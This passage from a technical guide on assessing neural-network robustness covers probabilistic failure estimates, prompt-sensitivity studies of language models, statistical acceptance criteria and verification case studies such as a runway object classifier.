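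A low probability of failure is harder to accept when the harm would be severe, especially if the system makes many decisions. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If each frame has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error, the system makes such an error about once every nine hours. The errors may also come in clusters, because a perturbation such as dirt on a lens affects every frame until someone cleans it. The 2025 guide, by contrast, interprets probabilistic robustness as the long-run share of independently generated perturbations that leave the output unchanged.

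The more basic weakness of a probability is that someone has to assume a distribution. Suppose that an engineer knows that each of the example network's readings has an error spread evenly over ±0.5, but not how the two errors are related:

| Relationship between the errors | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1/24 |
| Always equal, as with a shared fault | 1/8 |
| Always equal in size but opposite in direction | 0 |

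A datasheet that describes each sensor separately can't show which of these is right. The problem is worse for very small probabilities, which depend on the rarest perturbations. In one experiment on MNIST, Webb and colleagues used a minimum of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Such a figure is useful for comparing networks under the same artificial noise, but it has no value as a prediction of failures in use, since no one knows the distribution of real perturbations that precisely.

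One response is to allow for several possible distributions and report the highest violation probability. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for unknown perturbation distributions. In the example, an engineer who knows the distribution of each sensor's errors, but not how the errors are related, can still find an upper limit on the failure probability. The decision changes only if the second reading is below 1/6, which has probability 1/6. The failure probability is therefore at most 1/6, and some relationships between the errors reach that limit.

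This estimate gets closer to a worst-case test as the engineer makes fewer assumptions about how the errors are distributed. If the errors can follow any distribution within the budget, they could always produce the counterexample (0.5, 0). The highest possible violation probability is then 1, as it is for any budget that contains a counterexample.

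## Text inputs and language models

Text has no equivalent of raising a sensor reading by 0.1. Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. These numbers are only labels, so tokens with adjacent numbers can have unrelated meanings. If "safe" is number 4,210, number 4,211 might be "Tuesday", and an L∞ budget of 1 on these numbers would cover a set of unrelated sentences.

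Counting the changed words gives a more sensible number, but it is a poor guide to meaning. Inserting "not" into "The valve is safe to open" adds only one word but reverses the meaning, while rephrasing it as "You can open the valve without danger" changes most of the wording and keeps the meaning the same.

### Distances between texts

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Counted in words, the sentence with "not" is 1 edit from the original and the paraphrase is 7. Any limit that allows the paraphrase also allows the sentence with the opposite meaning. Counting letters doesn't help, since changing "safe" to "unsafe" takes two edits and so does misspelling "valve" as "vavle". Edit distance is still useful for limiting typing errors, as long as someone checks the meaning separately.

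Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. The simplest method averages the lists for the individual words. Inserting either "not" or "now" into the six-word sentence moves the average one-seventh of the way towards the inserted word's list, although only "not" reverses the sentence's meaning. More advanced embeddings take context into account, but an engineer has to check that they separate the two cases. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses embeddings to compare a model's outputs before and after a perturbation, and assumes that embedding distances agree with human judgements of similarity.

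Networks trained to compare sentences can also fail when one sentence contains "not". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two networks that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. One pair was "How can I become a biased person?" and "How can I become a person who is not biased?" The network based on BERT, an early language model, wrongly matched 18.6% of such pairs, while the one based on its successor, RoBERTa, matched none.

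Many studies therefore define the allowed perturbations as a set of checked rewrites instead of using a distance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a rewrite if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. The sentence with "not" fails this check if the question is whether the valve is safe. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. The rewrite kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

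A ban on "not" would exclude valid rewrites. For example, "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" sets the same requirement as "Answer using exactly eight words".

### CheckList

CheckList, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as a typo or a different city name, and requires the same output.
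- A directional expectation test states how the output should move. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline must not make its rating more than 0.1 more positive.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, as described earlier. The table shows how often five systems that rate a text as positive or negative failed some of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
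|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Minimum functionality: negated praise | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The last row used sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The systems, which date from 2019 and 2020, handled most typos but usually missed the negation, so a developer who ran only invariance tests would have overlooked their worst fault. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's perturbations to large language models, and ISO's draft of Part 3 uses its typo test as an example of a stability test.

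### Comparing free-text answers

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so an evaluator has to decide which differences count. There are four common measures:

- Exact match counts any difference in wording as a change, even between "It is safe" and "It's safe".
- The task score is the share of correct answers. It doesn't register a change from one wrong answer to another.
- Semantic similarity compares meanings, using embeddings or another language model. It may rate "safe" and "not safe" as nearly the same.
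- The change in the probability of the original answer can reveal an effect even when the answer itself stays the same.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, built an index on the last measure. Let x1 to xN be N wordings of a request, yj the model's response to wording xj, and Lj the number of tokens in that response. The sensitivity for this request is

ψ = (1 / (N(N − 1))) · Σi Σj (1/Lj) · |log(P(yj | xi) / P(yj | xj))|.

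POSIX is the average of ψ over many requests. Suppose a model answers two wordings of a request with the single token "yes", with probability 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. With natural logarithms, ψ is ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, while the other three measures show no change. Calculating ψ requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

The slope measures described earlier also apply to language models, because the numbers inside a model are continuous even though its text input is not. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to bound the difference in log probability between two prompts. This bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

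### Variation between repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same input. Most systems choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose unlikely ones. At temperature zero the system always takes the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and that the grouping can affect the result. Different groupings can change the order of the arithmetic, and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

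The size of this variation is uncertain. *M-GATE* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy varies by a few percentage points between repeated runs at fixed settings, with the most variation in models that write out long reasoning. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites double-digit changes at temperature zero. The two papers rely partly on the same experiments, so *M-GATE* may be describing typical changes and *Stochastic CHAOS* the largest ones. Evaluators should measure the variation in the system they are testing.

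Suppose a model answers "yes" in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 60% with a new wording, and answers "no" in the rest. The table gives the chance that two separate runs disagree.

| Runs compared | Chance of different answers |
|---|---|
| Original and new wording | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% |
| Original wording twice | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |
| New wording twice | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% |

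An evaluator who ran each wording once on many such questions would find that 44% of the answers changed. But two runs of the same wording disagree 40% of the time (the average of the last two rows), so changing the wording adds only 4 percentage points.

The average has to include both wordings, because subtracting only the original's variation can miss a large effect. If the new wording raised the chance of "yes" from 50% to 90%, the two wordings would disagree in 50% of pairs, as often as two runs of the original, so subtracting would leave zero.

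With few runs, the remaining difference may be due to chance. Suppose the evaluator runs each wording 20 times and gets 16 "yes" answers with one and 12 with the other. A permutation test shuffles the 40 answers between the two wordings many times. About 30% of the shuffles produce a gap at least this large, so the runs are weak evidence that the wording matters.

*Compared to What?* (2026) applies a permutation test to altered medical cases, with ten runs per prompt. It also tests whether an alteration has a larger effect than a harmless paraphrase. This comparison is needed because, according to *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025), ordinary statistical tests often find a significant change after a meaningless rewording.

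### Early studies of format and wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, separators and numbering style. They defined the spread as the highest accuracy minus the lowest over a set of equivalent formats. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference they reported was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Adding formats to a set can widen the spread but not narrow it, so figures based on different numbers of formats are not directly comparable.

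The format also affected which model scored higher. When either the 13- or 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the trailing version led by at least 2 points in another format.

Chatterjee and colleagues later found that the most disruptive perturbation depends on the task. For the basic version of Llama-2-7B, a new prompt template gave a POSIX value of 1.12 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.08 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity.

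### Differences caused by scoring

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In multiple-choice tests, evaluators often compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignore the text of its answer. Others search the text for a fixed pattern, and so reject correct answers in any other form.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored answers by option probabilities, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. A judge model isn't always necessary,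 since rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave almost the same stability on mathematics problems.

Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On the set of science questions, the answers to 86% of the questions were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, this was true of only 52%.

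A judge model can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two answers. One judge's usual choice stayed the same on eight of the ten questions, and the other's on seven. This is a small test of older models, and choosing the better answer is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. But the result supports the argument in *JudgeSense* (2026) that evaluators should measure the judge's own sensitivity.

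### Measurements on recent models

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change in each category, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
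|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Except for GPT-5, these models handled paraphrases well, which agrees with the results of Hua and colleagues. Typos remained a problem for all of them. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its average drop under word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, and picking the worst of several single runs tends to exaggerate the drop.

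They also divided the variance in correctness between the questions and their wording. All the variance would come from the questions if a model always got the same half right, whatever the wording, and all of it would come from the wording if the model got every question right under half of the wordings and none under the rest. The wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because they include run-to-run variation.

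In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of one requirement, the number of words in the answer. They used 100 tasks and ran each wording three times. The table gives the average for 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
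| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

Repeating the first instruction in a later experiment gave a result of 49.2%, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the large gaps. Errors by a judge model can't explain them either, because a program counted the words. Wording that people would misunderstand is also an unlikely cause. All five people who checked the wordings agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet that wording lowered the models' success rate by 12 points.

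Negative wording was only part of the problem. In a test of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction lowered the success rate from 54.9% to 36.7%. When models had to produce data in a strict format, the "avoid" wording worked best. The wording also changed the models' ranking, with Claude Opus 4.8 first on the standard instruction but fifth on "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first.

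Other behaviour can be much less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would deal with first in situations such as rain falling on both a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. It compared 262 prompts with paraphrases, running each paraphrase four times, and found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living being first.

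Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured run-to-run variation directly in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
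| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |
| Models responding differently to prompts | 12% | 11% |

With only one run per prompt, random variation in the number of ideas could easily look like an effect of the prompt. The prompts included deliberate strategies, such as asking the model to act as a creative person, so the 36% for originality does not measure sensitivity to small rewordings.

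*AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' answers, tests some of the newest models. Across six wordings of its task, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. Each new wording had only ten responses, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

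### Do newer models vary less?

The evidence is mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that padding affected the two commercial models less than the open ones, but word-level changes harmed both groups about equally. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models are still sensitive to prompts, though in different ways. They depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still react to phrasing, the requested output format or the available tools.

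Model size does not reliably predict prompt sensitivity either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the spread of ten small models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The spread was 3 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 92 points for one with 7 billion, and it did not correlate significantly with size. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open models and found no family that was consistently the least sensitive.

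The difference between Sclar and colleagues' 76 points and GPT-5's single-digit drops doesn't show that newer models vary less. The 76 is the most extreme result from many tasks, while the later figures are averages over six benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues also scored most of their tests by option probabilities, the method that made Gemma-2 look unstable. To find out whether there is a trend, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same prompts, score them the same way and repeat each run.

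## Setting and applying acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before the test, that turns a measurement into a pass or a fail. "The network must be robust to changes in brightness" is too vague to be one, because two testers could follow it and reach opposite results.

### The parts of a criterion

A complete criterion has seven parts. The table writes one out for a hypothetical network that reads speed-limit signs from a car's camera.

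| Part | Criterion for the sign reader |
|---|---|
| Domain | Undamaged speed-limit signs, at least 32 pixels wide in the image, seen by the front camera in daylight. Open road, rain and tunnel entrances are separate regions. |
| Perturbation set | Any brightness shift of up to 25 of the 255 steps, plus a separate error of up to 1 step in each pixel, with values then clipped to the range 0 to 255. Both changes apply to the camera's image before any rescaling. |
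| Output property | The network gives the correct speed limit for the original image and for every perturbed version. |
| Summary measure | The share of signs for which this property fails. |
| Threshold | Below 1% in every region. |
| Confidence | 95% in each region, based on independently chosen signs. |
| Unresolved cases | A sign counts as a failure if the verifier has not settled it within one hour. |

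Changing any part of a criterion can change the result. If the output property required only an unchanged label, a sign that the network always misreads would pass. If the tester tried one random perturbation per sign instead of covering them all, many fragile signs would pass.

### The threshold rules in ISO's draft

ISO's draft of Part 3 has a rule for each family of statistical methods:

| Method | Rule |
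|---|---|
| Performance drop | The system passes if its score falls by less than the limit between expected and unexpected conditions. |
| Targeted test, such as swapping letters | The system passes if the share of failing test cases is below the limit. |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The system passes if the violation probability is below a critical probability. |
| Separability, such as an estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation | There is no pass mark. Assessors should use the result only to compare models. |
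| Curvature | There is no pass mark. Assessors should use the result only to compare models. |

For the first three, the assessor must set the limit before the assessment, taking into account the task, the domain, the particular use, and existing knowledge and good practice. The draft leaves the numbers to the assessor.

The restriction on separability measures makes sense, given how CLEVER can produce falsely high scores.

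Developers who set no threshold at inception have to set one during design, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. This is practical, since they may not know at the start what a network can achieve. But a limit based on the baseline may only reflect the current network's performance, whether or not that performance is good enough for the intended use.

The rule for performance drops also needs a minimum score. If the largest permitted drop is 3 percentage points, a network that falls from 60% to 58% in fog passes, while one that falls from 97% to 93% fails, even though the second scores far higher with and without fog.

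The draft's rules also compare the measured value with the limit without requiring a margin for chance. Suppose a tester runs a network on 500 images with and without fog. Fog makes the network misclassify 30 images that it otherwise gets right, and classify correctly 10 that it otherwise gets wrong. Accuracy therefore drops by 20 images out of 500, or 4 percentage points, which passes a limit of 5. But the standard error is about 1.25 points, so the upper 95% confidence limit is about 6.1, and the test doesn't show that the drop across the whole domain is below 5 points.

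### How many trials a threshold needs

If a network fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation.

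A test that allows no failures will often reject a good network. The table shows this for a limit of 1%. Every row gives 95% confidence, provided the tester chooses the row before starting.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

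A network whose true failure rate is half the limit will usually fail the test, whichever row the tester picks. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs a true failure rate of about a tenth of the limit, or a much larger test.

Extending a test from 299 trials to 473 after one failure raises the chance of accepting a network with a true failure rate of 1% from 5% to about 7.6%, so the claimed confidence is no longer correct.

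The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester photographs 10 signs and tries 30 random perturbations of each photograph, for a total of 300 trials. If 1 sign in 20 is fragile, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 is fragile. The test then provides a lot of information about those 10 signs but little about any others. The sign reader's criterion therefore uses a different sign for each trial, and the verifier checks every perturbation of it.

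### Inputs that the verifier can't settle

Suppose a tester checks 1,000 inputs against a criterion that requires a robust accuracy of at least 75%. The verifier proves 700 inputs robust and leaves 80 unresolved, and the network fails on the other 220. The robust accuracy on these inputs is between 70% and 78%, so the result depends on the rule for the 80:

| Rule for unresolved inputs | Reported robust accuracy | Result |
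|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 700/1,000 = 70% | fail |
| Leave them out | 700/920 = 76.1% | pass |
| Count them as robust | 780/1,000 = 78% | pass |

Leaving out the unresolved inputs assumes that they are robust at the same rate as the resolved ones. It also means that poorer testing can produce a better result. If a weaker search found only 100 of the 220 counterexamples and left the other 120 inputs unresolved, the reported figure would rise to 700/800, or 87.5%.

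Counting them as failures avoids this problem but may reject a network that meets the requirement. Giving the verifier more time reduces that risk, as long as the criterion sets the time limit in advance. The network in the example passes if the verifier proves at least 50 of the 80. If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample and the criterion also requires 95% confidence, the verifier has to prove more than 70.

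A tester could also try random perturbations on the unresolved inputs. Passing those tests is weaker evidence than a proof, so a report should list these inputs separately.

### A runway object classifier

Unresolved cases dominated one of the results in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), a study of a prototype Airbus network that could warn pilots of objects on the ground. The images came from a project that recorded video on 400 flights. Each was a greyscale picture centred on one object and reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and classifies each image as aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative", meaning no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

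The researchers used Marabou to check these 1,145 images against noise within an L∞ ball, brightness shifts, and contrast changes around a fixed average of 0.2585.

Standard verifiers take a separate range for each input value, which makes it hard to specify a brightness change that shifts every pixel by the same amount. Elboher and colleagues solved this by adding a layer in front of the network that takes one extra input, b, and adds it to every pixel. The verifier then needs a range only for b, though pixel ranges can be added to combine brightness with noise. Changing contrast multiplies the pixel values by a factor, so the researchers had to build a separate network for each image and could not easily add noise.

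Researchers tested a grid of five noise levels and six brightness levels. A counterexample at one grid point also refutes every point with larger budgets, and a proof at one point also covers every point with smaller budgets. The boundary between proved and refuted points is therefore a staircase, and the verifier only has to check points along it. This saved 59% of the queries. A binary search saved 62% of the contrast queries.

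The table shows some of the results. Elboher and colleagues allowed 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image. For noise and brightness, they excluded 48 images whose analysis ran out of time, which left 1,097.

| Perturbation | Images | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, up to ±10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to ±50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
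| Brightness, up to ±0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to ±0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The study set no pass mark, but the row for noise of 0.05 shows how much a rule for unresolved cases would matter. Of the 1,342 test images, 585 are unresolved, including the excluded images. Robust accuracy is 18% if the unresolved images count as failures, 61% if they count as robust, and 31% if they are left out.

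The rule may have varied within the study. For noise of 0.05 combined with brightness of 0.5, the published counts are 52 proofs and 1,093 counterexamples. Their total, 1,145, is more than the 1,097 images analysed but equals the number of correctly classified images, so the researchers may have counted the unresolved images as failures in this one case.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Noise of 0.05 caused at least 325 failures, while brightness shifts ten times as large caused 139. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can partly reduce camera noise, while brightness and contrast depend on unpredictable outdoor conditions. But a camera's random noise is very unlikely to produce the worst pattern in the L∞ ball, so the counterexamples don't show that camera noise would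 often cause failures.

The large brightness shifts have another problem, because the researchers' formula adds b to every pixel without clipping the result. A shift of −0.5 takes a pixel of average brightness to about −0.24, which a camera would record as 0. The set that the verifier checked doesn't include the clipped image, so a proof for this shift doesn't cover the dark image that the camera would produce.

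### Regions and expected use

A single figure for the whole domain can hide a region where the network does badly. Suppose that the sign reader gives these results:

| Region | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16% |
| Rain | 15% | 0.8% | 0.12% |
| Tunnel entrances | 5% | 12% | 0.60% |
| All | 100% | | 0.88% |

The total misread rate is below 1%, but the network misreads about one sign in eight at tunnel entrances. The total also depends on where people drive, and rises to about 1.5% in a mountain region where tunnel entrances make up 10% of use and open road 75%.

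ISO's draft therefore requires assessors to evaluate each region of the domain against its own threshold and to justify how they divide the domain, so that the division doesn't skew the result. For example, if the developer merged tunnel entrances with open road, the combined region would have a failure rate of 0.89%, and every region would pass.

Each region requires its own 299 trials, so adding regions increases the amount of data needed. It also makes it harder for a good network to pass. A network with a true failure rate of 0.1% everywhere has a 41% chance of passing the tests for three regions and only a 5% chance of passing them for ten. Testers should create a region when they have a reason to expect different behaviour there, and allow for a few failures in larger samples.

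Averages of worst-case measures can mislead in the same way, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. The example network has a robustness radius of 0.375 at (1, 0.5) but only 0.025 at (0.65, 0.15). The average radius is 0.2, but a perturbation just over 0.025 can change the network's decision at the second point.

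### Weighting small cells by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, take the idea of regions much further. They estimate the probability that a network will misclassify the next input it receives in use. An operational profile describes how likely each input is. Their method has four steps:

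1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for one correct label to apply throughout each cell. They base the size on the smallest distance between examples of different classes.
2. Estimate from data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the network misclassifies.
4. Multiply each cell's misclassification rate by its probability of use, and add up the results.

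They tried it on points in a square, from a challenge set by Siemens, and on two image collections:

| Data | Ordinary test error | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting can raise or lower the rate. In the square, the network makes most of its errors near the middle, where inputs are common, so weighting raises the rate. On MNIST, weighting cuts the rate by about two-thirds, which means the cells used most often are more robust than the rest.

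The square has 62,500 cells, few enough to check them all. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so checking every cell is impossible for images. Zhao and colleagues compressed each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16, divided up this smaller space, and checked only the cells with the highest estimated use. They suggest counting the unchecked cells as complete failures if a cautious figure is needed.

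The least convincing step is how the method labels cells that contain no data. It takes the label that the network most often predicts in each cell as correct, so if the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its estimated failure rate there is zero. Zhao and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption if some regions are very bad, and suggest that people label examples from such regions. They are cautious about cells with conflicting labels, which they count as complete failures.

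The method also assumes that the data reflect actual use. Developers often collect similar numbers of examples for every class, even if some classes are rare in practice. They could instead estimate the operational profile from unlabelled recordings.

The confidence limits also need checking. For the square, Zhao and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives this figure only if the numbers they list as variances are in fact standard deviations. If they are variances, the upper limit is about 0.88%, and the network would fail a 0.5% threshold that it otherwise passes.

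### Verified regions in SAFESCAD

SAFESCAD is a project on cars that share control with their drivers. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe its verification method in guidance published by the University of York. Their example is a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. They use a verifier such as Marabou to find three distances for each input:

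- local robustness: the robustness radius
- targeted robustness: the smallest perturbation that causes one particular wrong prediction
- sensitivity: the smallest change in one input value, with the others fixed, that changes the prediction

This meaning of sensitivity is narrower than those given earlier, and a smaller distance means a more sensitive network. A tester can also measure increases and decreases separately. In the example network at (1, 0.5), the decision changes if x1 falls by 1 or x2 falls by 0.5, but no increase in either reading alone can change it. If both fall together, 0.375 is enough, so testing one value at a time can't replace the local robustness test.

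All three results apply only around individual inputs. To cover more of the domain, the method uses DeepSafe, which groups similar data points that have the same label. The verifier then finds how far an input can move from each group's centre before the network's label changes. The centre and this distance define a "safe region".

If one group were centred on (1, 0.5), the example network's safe region would be a square with x1 between 0.625 and 1.375 and x2 between 0.125 and 0.875. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using such regions as guards while the system is running. A sensor reading of (0.9, 0.4) is inside the square, so the proof applies. A reading of (0.6, 0.4) is just outside. The network still classifies it as A, with a margin of 0.8, but the proof doesn't cover it, so the guard might hand the decision to a person.

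A criterion for a guarded system should set a minimum coverage, such as "at least 95% of inputs recorded in use must fall inside a safe region". Without that minimum, a developer could keep only a few tiny regions where the proof always holds, and the system would hand over almost every decision.

The word "safe" overstates what has been proved, because the label may still be wrong for an unseen input. Whether it is wrong depends on how well the group represents the inputs around it.

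Verification results can also help design the rest of the system. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes DeepDECS, a method that uses network verification and measures of uncertainty to build a controller from a probabilistic model. A controller with information about each prediction's reliability could, for example, warn the driver earlier when a prediction is unverified.

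### From a pass to "safe enough"

To conclude that a network is safe enough to use because it meets its criterion, an assessor also has to accept that the test inputs represent actual use, that the perturbation set is realistic, that the output property captures the dangerous errors, and that someone has justified the threshold. Any of these claims can be false even when the test result is valid.

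Representative inputs are hard to obtain because the system will meet conditions that its developers didn't record. The University of York asks for evidence on every operating scenario the developers have defined, and for test data that are separate from the training data. In its draft, ISO goes slightly further and asks for test sets that are, as far as practical, "semantically" independent of the training sets. Two frames from the same taxiing video are different images of nearly the same scene. Putting one in the training set and the other in the test set would make the test too easy, so developers should assign each flight entirely to one set.

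A perturbation set can be unrealistic because it is too small or too large. If it leaves out dirt on the lens, for example, it is too small, and passing the test shows nothing about dirty lenses. A set that includes patterns that never occur is too large, and the network may fail on it for reasons that don't matter. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues warn that testing that ignores expected use may waste its budget on unrealistic or very rare failures. They propose searching for adversarial examples that are fairly likely to occur in operation. This approach doesn't suit systems that face attackers.

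The output property should reflect the harm that an error would cause. Elboher and colleagues counted every change of class as a failure. If the runway classifier labels a vehicle as an aircraft, the pilot still gets a warning, but if it labels a person "negative", the pilot gets none. A safety criterion could limit the second error more strictly. The direction of the error also matters in SAFESCAD, where Grese and Pasareanu give the example of proving that a fast reaction will not be labelled slow. The opposite error seems more dangerous when a car is about to hand over control, because the system could treat a slow driver as able to react in time.

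The threshold has to be based on what the whole system can tolerate. Dong and colleagues start from a safety target for the system and work down to the network. They identify hazards systematically, then use fault trees to show which combinations of component failures lead to each hazard. They judge the target itself by existing principles of safety regulation, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as a human or a system without machine learning.

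Suppose a car misses a pedestrian only if its camera network and its laser scanner both fail, and the target is at most one miss per million encounters. If the scanner misses 1 in 1,000 and the two fail independently, the network can also miss up to 1 in 1,000 and still meet the target. A tester could support that limit with 2,995 trials without a failure.

Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in heavy fog, where each device misses 5% of pedestrians. Fog adds only 0.05 percentage points to each device's overall miss rate, so both can still meet the limit of 0.1%. But even if their failures within the fog are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 25 of every million encounters, which is 25 times the target. An assessor can justify a threshold for the network alone only if they have also looked for conditions that affect its backup.

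### Accuracy and tuning to the test

Strict robustness criteria may lead developers to deploy a network that makes more errors in ordinary use. Suppose network P is correct on 96% of unperturbed inputs and has a robust accuracy of 70%, while the figures for network Q are 90% and 78%. With a threshold of 75% robust accuracy, Q passes and P fails. Yet Q makes fewer errors overall only if more than 43% of inputs in use carry a worst-case perturbation, which is very unlikely for a system without attackers.

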